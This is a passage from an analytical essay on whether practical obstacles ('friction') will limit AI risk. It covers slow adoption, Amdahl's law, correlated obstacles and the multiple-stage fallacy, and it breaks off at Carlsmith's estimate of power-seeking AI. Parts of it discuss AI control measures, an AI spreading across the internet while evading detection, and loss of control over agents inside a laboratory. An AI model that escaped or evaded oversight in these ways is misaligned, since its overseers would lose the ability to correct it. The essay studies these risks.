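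"Eventually" is a very long way off. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the formula would overtake the 1.307ⁿ method at about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats even brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Someone who relied on ETH to say that a hard 3-SAT problem with a thousand variables would stay hard has lost the theorem they hoped for, but the problem is no easier in practice. Practice never depended much on ETH, because ETH concerned the worst 3-SAT formulas of each size, and engineers have long used programs that quickly solve many large, ordinary ones.

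The other two limits concerned everyday tasks. 3SUM is the task of checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the task of finding the distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and researchers had assumed that no method could reduce either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude had discovered.

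For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the smaller exponent saves less than 2%. The saving reaches a factor of two when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, or the network has about 10⁶⁰² points. These figures ignore constant factors, which the paper calls enormous. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents, and they deliberately left out some slightly better but more complicated algorithms. Karingula and Lovett (2026) accepted weaker exponents in exchange for simplicity in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. The size of this first gain therefore doesn't show how far the exponents will eventually improve, though a theoretical record can improve for decades without changing the programs people run.

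Some limits on these problems had been proved, and the proofs still stand, but they apply only to certain methods, as Rutherford's energy balance did. For example, any method for APSP that only adds path lengths and compares them needs about n³ steps. The new algorithm instead converts the distances into a question about triangles in a network and counts the triangles by multiplying whole numbers. A slightly more general kind of comparison was already known to solve 3SUM with far fewer steps, which hinted that the proofs covered too little.

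The assumed part rested on failed attempts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with a different algebraic identity, and the identity that worked dates from 1981. There was also less evidence than there seemed to be. Researchers had shown that many problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP, and each link seemed to add support, but because of these links, one discovery sped up a whole family of problems. Others, such as finding three points on a line, got no faster algorithm but lost the evidence that they were hard.

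People can easily conclude that no method exists when they only know of none. Before ETH was refuted, a journal had published a claimed proof that general satisfiability problems require exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, objected that the proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

The refutation of ETH does not itself endanger encryption. The best factoring methods were already faster than exponential in the length of the number, which is one reason RSA keys are so long. Computational Complexity notes that the result brings nothing new even for some problems closely related to 3-SAT, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. It adds that the consequences people had drawn from ETH may still be true.

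Some limits hold no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Claude Shannon proved that if a message is encrypted with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about its contents beyond its length. But this guarantee depends on clerks using each key only once. Soviet agencies reused some of their keys in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

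### Obstacles that people keep up on purpose

*Levels of Friction*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, usefully separates kinds of obstacle by sorting activities into seven levels according to how hard they are in practice. Level 0 is automatic or the default, level 1 is legal with almost no friction, and level 2 is available but annoying. Level 3 is illegal or tricky. At level 4 the authorities will try to stop you or ruin your life, and at level 5, which includes terrorism and nuclear weapons, they will "move the world to stop you". Level 6 is physically impossible, like perpetual motion.

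Nuclear weapons are one step below the top of Mowshowitz's scale of friction, although the physics has been public for generations. Obstacles at levels 4 and 5 last only as long as people keep enforcing them. Sports betting in America shows what can happen when people stop enforcing an obstacle. Mowshowitz writes that after it moved from level 2 to level 1, advertisements were everywhere and participation rose sharply.

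Level 2 also contains a more fragile sort of friction, which he calls load-bearing: an annoyance that an institution comes to depend on, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. Employers could read every job application because applying was tedious, and courts could cope with the number of lawsuits because suing was expensive. AI makes applying less tedious and suing less expensive, and he writes that it has already flooded public application forms in software hiring. The expense of following a suspect was also friction of this kind. Because nobody is in charge of such an obstacle, nobody notices that it needs replacing until it is gone.

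Mowshowitz recommends deliberately adding new friction where something depended on the old friction, preferably as a fee, because somebody at least receives the money, while wasted time is lost. He also warns that more capable AI may bring activities at levels 3 to 5 within reach, and perhaps a few that people wrongly placed at level 6. Until October, many computer scientists would have placed a fast algorithm for 3-SAT close to level 6.

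People defend much of the friction in government as useful. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, an article accompanying a 2026 interview about Schneier's work on AI and democracy, Gao calls friction a pillar of democracy because it forces deliberation and restrains those in power. But Gao does not want to keep all of it. Language barriers shut citizens out of public life, and machine translation helps to remove them in the European Union and Canada. Surveillance cameras and software, by contrast, remove friction that places a practical limit on the state's power.

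Gao finds some reassurance in OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War, which forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance. The ban is a deliberate obstacle, but a weak one compared with nuclear inspections. OpenAI and the department can change the contract, the department can look for another supplier, and the people the ban protects are not parties to the contract.

### Tests of durability

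These cases suggest five tests for the claim that something is too hard to do to be worth worrying about. The table applies them to obstacles from this history and to the tedious work that once slowed hackers.

| Obstacle to | Is the limit physical or proved? | Is someone maintaining it? | Does anyone profit from removing it? | Is there a substitute route? | Does it yield to cheap labour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
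| New nuclear states | No | Yes, many governments | A few governments | Yes, plutonium or uranium, and bought designs | Partly |
| Driverless cars, as of 2015 | No | Only through safety rules | Yes, many companies | Yes, mapped areas and remote staff | Slowly, since it also needs road miles |
| Diamond nanobots | Disputed | No | Very few so far | Yes, engineered microbes | Unknown |
| Solving the worst 3-SAT problems | Not proved | No | Yes | Often, since many real problems are easier | In theory, but not yet in practice |
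| Tedious steps in hacking | No | Sometimes | Yes, criminals and states | Often | Yes |

The strongest reason to expect an obstacle to last is that a physical law or theorem rules out overcoming it. Such reasons are rare, and each applies only to the methods and conditions covered by the proof. Someone who claims to have one should be able to name the law or theorem. If they can't, they probably know only that every attempt so far has failed.

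Maintenance can keep an obstacle in place for generations. Anyone who relies on one should ask who pays for its upkeep, whether those people could notice it failing, and what would make them stop paying. Khan's career suggests also asking how many insiders could undo it.

Under the profit test, a large reward for removing an obstacle means that people will keep trying, but also that an obstacle which remains has survived a serious attempt. An obstacle that nobody has had a reason to remove may be strong, or it may fall to the first well-funded effort. Reassurance based on such an untested obstacle needs a wider margin of error, especially if a new use for the technology is about to create a reward for removing it.

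Substitute routes matter most when the speaker is really making a claim about a harm. All the evidence against diamond nanobots could be correct without changing the risk from engineered microbes. AI is changing the answers to the labour test faster than the answers to the other tests. Obstacles that consist of reading, searching and trying again are now weak, but those that require waiting for cells to grow, driving millions of miles or building a plant that satellites can see will take longer to overcome.

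The tests have the same weakness as Clarke's two kinds of failure, since the table is easier to fill in with hindsight. They are also better at showing whether an obstacle will fall than when. In 2015 no physical law ruled out driverless cars, rich companies were backing them, and an easier version of the task was available, so every test suggested that the obstacle would fall. It did, but driverless rides took years to become available.

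## Slow adoption as a reason to expect safety

Driverless taxis now work, but people still drive on nearly all car journeys. The most developed argument from friction in the AI debate rests on this delay between a technology working and most people using it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, over decades.

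Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the time that people, companies and laws need to change. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, so a better model does not refute their argument the way it can refute most friction arguments, which depend on something that current models cannot do.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads.

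A breakthrough in the laboratory directly speeds up only the first stage of adoption, developing the model. If a laboratory releases a model that can summarise medical records, somebody still has to build a product that works with a hospital's files, the hospital has to buy it, and doctors have to change their routines. Insurers and courts also have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

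Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on safety-critical fields is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of the delay to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would happen only after the doctor suspected an infection.

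The sepsis case shows why hospitals should adopt such tools slowly, but it also counts against expecting that they will. Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool before independent researchers measured how badly it performed.

Adoption also looked slow outside these fields. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The step from slow diffusion to safety goes roughly like this:

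1. AI does most of its good and harm when people put it to use, so the speed at which laboratories improve it matters less.
2. Where mistakes are costly, people extend its use slowly, and regulators can slow them further.
3. Failures therefore appear while little depends on the system, and people have time to correct them.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of correction. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators introduced new curbs, but only after trading firms had adopted automated programs widely enough to disrupt the whole market, so the second step of the argument failed in this case.

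### Later clarifications

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They stressed the difference between deployment and diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Their example was OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. O'Reilly reports that almost a year after these came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them on any given day.

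That example also shows how quickly this kind of friction can disappear. GPT-5 chooses automatically when to reason, so users did not have to learn when to turn reasoning on. When OpenAI released it, use of reasoning rose dramatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted.

More importantly, they separated their economic case from their safety case. The economic case rests on barriers to diffusion, while the safety case rests mainly on control, meaning measures such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can reach. They think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Someone could accept either case and reject the other. Readers who take slow adoption as the main reason for the authors' confidence about safety therefore overstate its role in the argument. But they still summarize their thesis by saying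 that people need not worry so much about the speed of AI development, because risks arise at deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also qualified the forecast. They doubted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then make further improvements, would overcome barriers outside the laboratory. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. Narayanan gave this condition more prominence in a July 2026 conference talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still expected organisations to take decades to adapt, and thought even software companies had barely begun.

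### Electric motors in factories

The historical support comes mainly from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, according to David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. They did not reach about half until around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the decade after that.

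A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then lay out factories around production lines, with machines in the order the work required. That took new buildings, new ways of organising work and differently trained workers, and few owners would scrap a sound building to make the change.

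This is good evidence that the economic benefits of a general technology can lag decades behind its invention. It has two weaknesses as evidence about danger. First, the harm came before the productivity gains, since high-voltage street wires were killing people in New York in the 1880s. Second, the forty-year lag is for manufacturing as a whole. David noted that fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, could take full advantage of electric motors earlier. Organisations with no old factory to protect had much less reason to wait, and a criminal group or an AI laboratory seems closer to one of these than to an established textile mill.

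### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In his talk, Narayanan overstates this as a forecast that radiologists would be practically extinct in five years, but anyone who took Hinton's advice would still have made a mistake.

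Narayanan reports that employment in radiology has grown since then. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Works in Progress magazine found that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025. Both figures are consistent with Narayanan's claim, but they cover only one hospital group and training places, not total employment, and they predate the models of 2026. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

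People often cite radiology as a case of slow adoption, but Narayanan says that radiologists are adopting AI enthusiastically. He attributes the growth in radiology jobs partly to people ordering more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The case is therefore better evidence that a profession can survive a technology than that it will adopt it slowly. It is also somewhat reassuring about safety, because a doctor who knows the work is still there to notice mistakes.

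### Use without permission

The best-known reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander wrote with his collaborators on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff to use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone without asking anyone.

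They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They think this happened because a language model works in ordinary language, much as a junior colleague would, so people can fit it into their work without help.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures lump together very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between this 12% and the other survey's 76% is too wide to be chance, so the two surveys must have asked about different things or different doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that asking for a second opinion is a fairly safe use. But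 their critics have shown that formal approval doesn't reliably indicate what professionals do, and a regulator who counts only approved products will learn about a failure late.

Whether the fastest or the average adopter matters depends on how many adopters the harm requires. Say 100 groups could each misuse a new ability, and each takes 20 years on average to adopt it, with the same chance of doing so in any year. If they decide independently, the expected wait for the first adopter is 20 years divided by 100, or about ten weeks. Mass unemployment would require most employers to adopt AI, so the average is the right figure for that harm.

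Alexander and his co-authors say that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter most in their scenario. Their evidence on governments and armed forces is thin. They mention a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, but the contracts don't show what soldiers do with the products. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because much of it is classified, so neither side has much to say about a field in which mistakes could do great harm.

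### Programmers in 2026

Programmers took up AI earlier than most professions, so their experience is early evidence of how much friction still slows adoption once people have the tools. Two 2026 studies seem at first to disagree.

The first, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues (July 2026), followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. Management's order evidently removed much of the usual delay. But the reversal rate is a limited check on quality, because a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices.

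Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

The results are compatible, since a proposed change comes well before a release. They also fit Narayanan's account of software work, in which writing and fixing code was only about a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, integrating it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. The results are the best recent evidence for the normal-technology view, because the friction persisted in a profession that had adopted the tools quickly.

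The programmers were held back mostly by the need to satisfy other people. A commercial release needs customers, support and a reputation for reliability. Someone writing a program to break into a company needs none of these, and a laboratory writing code for its own experiments needs few of them.

### Attackers

Hospitals adopt AI slowly because a failure can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit. Attackers have no regulator to satisfy and usually lose little when an attempt fails. Narayanan reported in his talk that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but measures of reliability, such as whether an agent succeeds every time at a task it can do, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliability is a good reason to keep agents from running a pharmacy, but it matters much less to an attacker, who can try again.

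Attackers do face some friction in adopting AI. Criminals with a profitable method have little reason to change it, and they have to learn how to use new tools. The rise in AI-assisted attacks began about five months after Anthropic described Mythos Preview's exploits. That gap is an imprecise measure of the delay because many of the attackers were using weaker models, but it suggests a delay of months rather than the decades described in the essay.

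Slow adoption also holds back defenders, many of whom had still not taken ordinary precautions when those attacks came. A hospital that is slow to change is protected from its own untested AI, but its computer systems remain exposed to attackers who use AI.

### Laboratories that use their own models

An AI laboratory faces far fewer obstacles to adopting AI than a hospital does. Its staff understand the models, can use them before anyone else and need no outside approval. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI use was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

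METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

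The size of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when models from other laboratories were included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, on which AI does best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted, and outsiders can't test those.

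Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated what such a speed-up would require. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress and grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that

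rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments),

then labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. And since easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, she guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve, which is encouraging for her model but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own speed.

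If Cotra is right that even a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubled the pace, then laboratories have bottlenecks of their own, chiefly computing power for experiments. A defender of friction can fairly cite this, but the bottleneck in her model isn't slow adoption, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most to a friction argument. More generally, METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

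Research can speed up without causing a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

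Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this and keep most of their economic forecast. A drug designed in an afternoon still has to go through clinical trials that can take ten years or more, and a laboratory can't shorten those by improving its models. The assessment weakens the safety argument more, because laboratories use AI in their own research. A laboratory that gives agents access to its code and computers has deployed them for the purposes of risk, and it can do this on the day a model is finished. If those agents behaved badly, the slow pace of hospitals and insurers would not delay the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on control to answer this, and a laboratory has less time to work out how to control its agents when models improve twice as fast.

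### Which risks slow adoption affects

The table sorts the risks by whose adoption they depend on.

| Risk | Who has to adopt AI | What slow adoption does |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of many jobs | Most employers | Spreads the loss over years |
| AI failures in hospitals, courts or power grids | Those institutions | Limits the damage and allows correction, if someone is checking |
| People gradually handing important decisions to AI | Much of society | Delays it without preventing it |
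| AI-assisted hacking | A few attackers | Delays them by months at most, and delays defenders too |
| Biological weapons | One capable team | Very little, though laboratory skill may still stop them |
| Loss of control over AI inside a laboratory | One laboratory | Almost nothing |

The first three rows of the table cover much of what people fear from AI, and for those the essay gives good reasons to expect time to respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to the essay, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. That risk belongs in the second half of the table because a single group could cause the harm, whatever share of working hours everyone else spends using AI.

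Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against these risks, meaning defences that limit the damage whoever causes it, rather than relying on slow adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call resilience the most neglected part of the response and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they do not count on keeping them from people who would misuse them. But the companies, hospitals and government agencies that the 2025 essay describes as slow to adopt AI would also have to adopt these defences. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation partly to find out how those institutions could change faster.

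## How several obstacles combine

An AI system trying to spread across the internet would have to find vulnerable machines, break into them, install a model and avoid detection. Most of the harms people fear from AI involve several steps like these, so people often answer a warning with a list of obstacles. How reassuring the list should be depends on how the obstacles combine, not only on how many there are, since five may protect little better than one and a single obstacle can block a dozen routes to the same harm.

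### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only to the extent that the program spends time on that part. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *AI’s most important number has never been measured* applies this to office work. If a quarter of a job has to stay at its old pace, the whole job can get at most four times faster, and if a tenth has to, at most ten times.

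Take a project with ten steps that each need 10 hours of a person's time, and let automation make a step 100 times faster.

| Steps automated | Total hours | Times faster than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose a project has ten steps that take 10 hours each, and automating a step cuts its time to 0.1 hours. Automating nine steps cuts the project from 100 hours to 10.9, and automating the tenth cuts it to 1. Each step saves the same 9.9 hours, but automating the first five only about doubles the project's speed, while automating the last makes it almost eleven times faster. If engineers automated one step a year, anyone who measured only total project time would see moderate progress for nine years and badly underestimate the speedup in the tenth.

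The last manual step also limits scale. With nine steps automated, a thousand projects still need 10,000 hours of human work, or about five years for one person, but they need almost none once all ten are automated. Liang (2026) reaches a similar result in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, using a simple model of people working with AI agents. In the model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as some fixed share of the decisions needs human judgement. It stops growing only when that share reaches zero, with no gradual transition.

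Programming offers a rough check. Narayanan puts coding at about a third of a software job, so even instant coding could make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster. The 30% rise in software releases is within that limit, but the rise in coding activity is well outside it. Thomas Kwa of METR has pointed out that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, it would limit the amount of code too. Programmers were evidently producing more code for each release, and some of that code may have been of little use.

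### The dispute over AI research

In April 2025 a forum post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, used the law as a friction argument against the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecast estimated that people working without AI help or extra computing power would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. It shortened this to a few years by assuming that AI would speed up research, eventually by a factor of 2,000. The post objected that such a speed-up requires nearly every activity in AI research to get faster, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that some of these would surely be hard to automate.

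The forecasters had two answers. First, the amount of work in each step isn't fixed. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, AI can still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Second, their "superhuman AI researcher" was defined to match or beat the best people at practically every part of the job, so there would be no slow human step left. The post's author accepted that the Amdahl argument had mostly rested on misreading this milestone. Both sides accepted Amdahl's law but still disagreed about how soon an AI system could do the whole job, which the law can't settle.

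People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that nothing important happens until AI automates the last step. METR (2026) criticised a risk report that Anthropic published in February, partly because its argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In the ten-step project, the work is already nine times faster while one step is still entirely manual.

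### Weak links

Amdahl's law is about time, while the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) is about quality. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task can ruin a product no matter how well people do the others. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the wider family of "weak-link" models in economics back to Kremer's.

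Steady progress on individual steps can look sudden in the overall result because the success rates of the steps multiply. If an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes the intrusion in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that productivity doesn't rise in proportion to improvements in AI, in a model where firms can join neighbouring AI steps into chains.

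Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. The paper is about ordinary jobs, but the same should be true of a hacker. If a machine handles nine of ten obstacles, the hacker may find the tenth easier because they can spend all their time on it.

The most detailed recent case for bottlenecks comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The key quantity in their model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy became infinitely productive, total output would be multiplied by

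(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. Making all mental work doable at a computer infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if it is 0.5. At 0.75, output would more than triple, so the size of the gain depends heavily on σ.

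They also simulated future growth, letting automation produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

These results are preliminary and depend on a shaky measurement, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over in the past. They found that in American private business, machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. When they halved ChatGPT's figure for the pace of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Coey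 (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links.

Even if economists are right that weak links will slow AI's effect on growth, it doesn't follow that they will slow its dangers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". A saboteur needs to break only one of the links an economy depends on. His example is an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The saboteur must also complete a chain of steps, though, so a bottleneck protects against sabotage if it falls within that chain. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals, for example, wouldn't hinder the attack.

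### Obstacles that fall together

The ten-step project example considered only how long the work would take. Forecasters often need to know the probability that every obstacle will be overcome by a certain date. Suppose a harm can occur only if five obstacles are overcome, and each has a 30% chance of being overcome by that date. If the obstacles are independent, the chance that all five are overcome is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

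Now say there is one general advance, with a 25% chance of happening, that would weaken all five. If it happens, each obstacle falls with probability 90%. If it doesn't, each falls with probability 10%. The chance for any one obstacle is still

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%,

but the chance that all five fall is

0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 14.8%.

That is about sixty times the first answer, although the estimate for each individual obstacle is unchanged. Even if experts were right about each of the five obstacles, a reader who multiplied their figures would still get the combined figure badly wrong.

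AI is a plausible source of such advances. The general improvements behind Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits would also help an agent find machines, install software on them and recover from errors. Several obstacles that all require skilled computer work may therefore be more like one obstacle than several separate ones.

A common cause can also help, by making it more likely that all the obstacles remain. In the example, either few or no obstacles are overcome by the date or nearly all of them are, and the chance that all five remain is 44%, compared with 17% if they are independent.

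### More than one route

In a chain every obstacle has to fall, but sometimes a harm can come about in several ways and any one of them is enough. If there are four independent routes, each with a 10% chance of opening, the chance that at least one opens is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Someone who judged each of the four routes unlikely would be right every time but would still miss that the total risk is more than one in three. A series of sound friction arguments can therefore be falsely reassuring when taken together.

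A shared cause makes a set of alternative routes less dangerous, although it weakens a chain of obstacles. If the four routes always open or stay shut together, the chance that at least one opens is only 10%, lower than if they were independent.

People who warn of disaster can misuse this arithmetic as easily as people who offer reassurance can misuse chains. Twenty speculative routes to disaster at 10% each give an 88% chance that it happens. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is 18%. Few people can intuitively tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance for something that has never happened, so a long list of routes deserves as much suspicion as a long list of obstacles.

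### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named the misuse of chains of probabilities in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

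Yudkowsky identified three errors in arguments of this kind:

1. People multiply the chance of each stage as it looks today, when they should use its chance in a world where all the earlier stages have already happened. Even those who know this rarely adjust far enough, because imagining a surprise changes one's mind less than seeing it.
2. They leave out other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary.
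3. They avoid extreme probabilities. A person who never goes above 80% will give any ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, and a motivated sceptic can always add more stages.

He also attacked a post in which the blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, that every step was required, and that he had wanted the answer to come out high. He thought breaking a question into steps was usually helpful because it makes people consider what has to go right.

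As a matter of mathematics, the method is sound. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

whether or not they are independent. The five obstacles with a common cause show this. The first has a 30% chance of falling. If it falls, the chance that the general advance has happened rises from 25% to 75%, so the second obstacle's chance rises to 70%. The third then has an 87% chance, and the last two have 90% each. Multiplying these gives 14.8%, the correct answer.

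The difficulty is psychological, because a forecaster has to write down 90% for the fifth obstacle while believing today that it has a 30% chance. Kaufman granted that this is hard and called it a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

Neither side offered much evidence about how often the method fails. Yudkowsky chose Silver's forecast after it had started to go wrong, and he allowed that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely use the method, with fair success, to predict what share of visitors will become customers. But a business can measure what happens at each stage among people who have passed the earlier ones, while nobody has such data for a new kind of catastrophe.

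### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known estimate of this kind in the AI debate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would take power from humanity and so destroy its long-term potential. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

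| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
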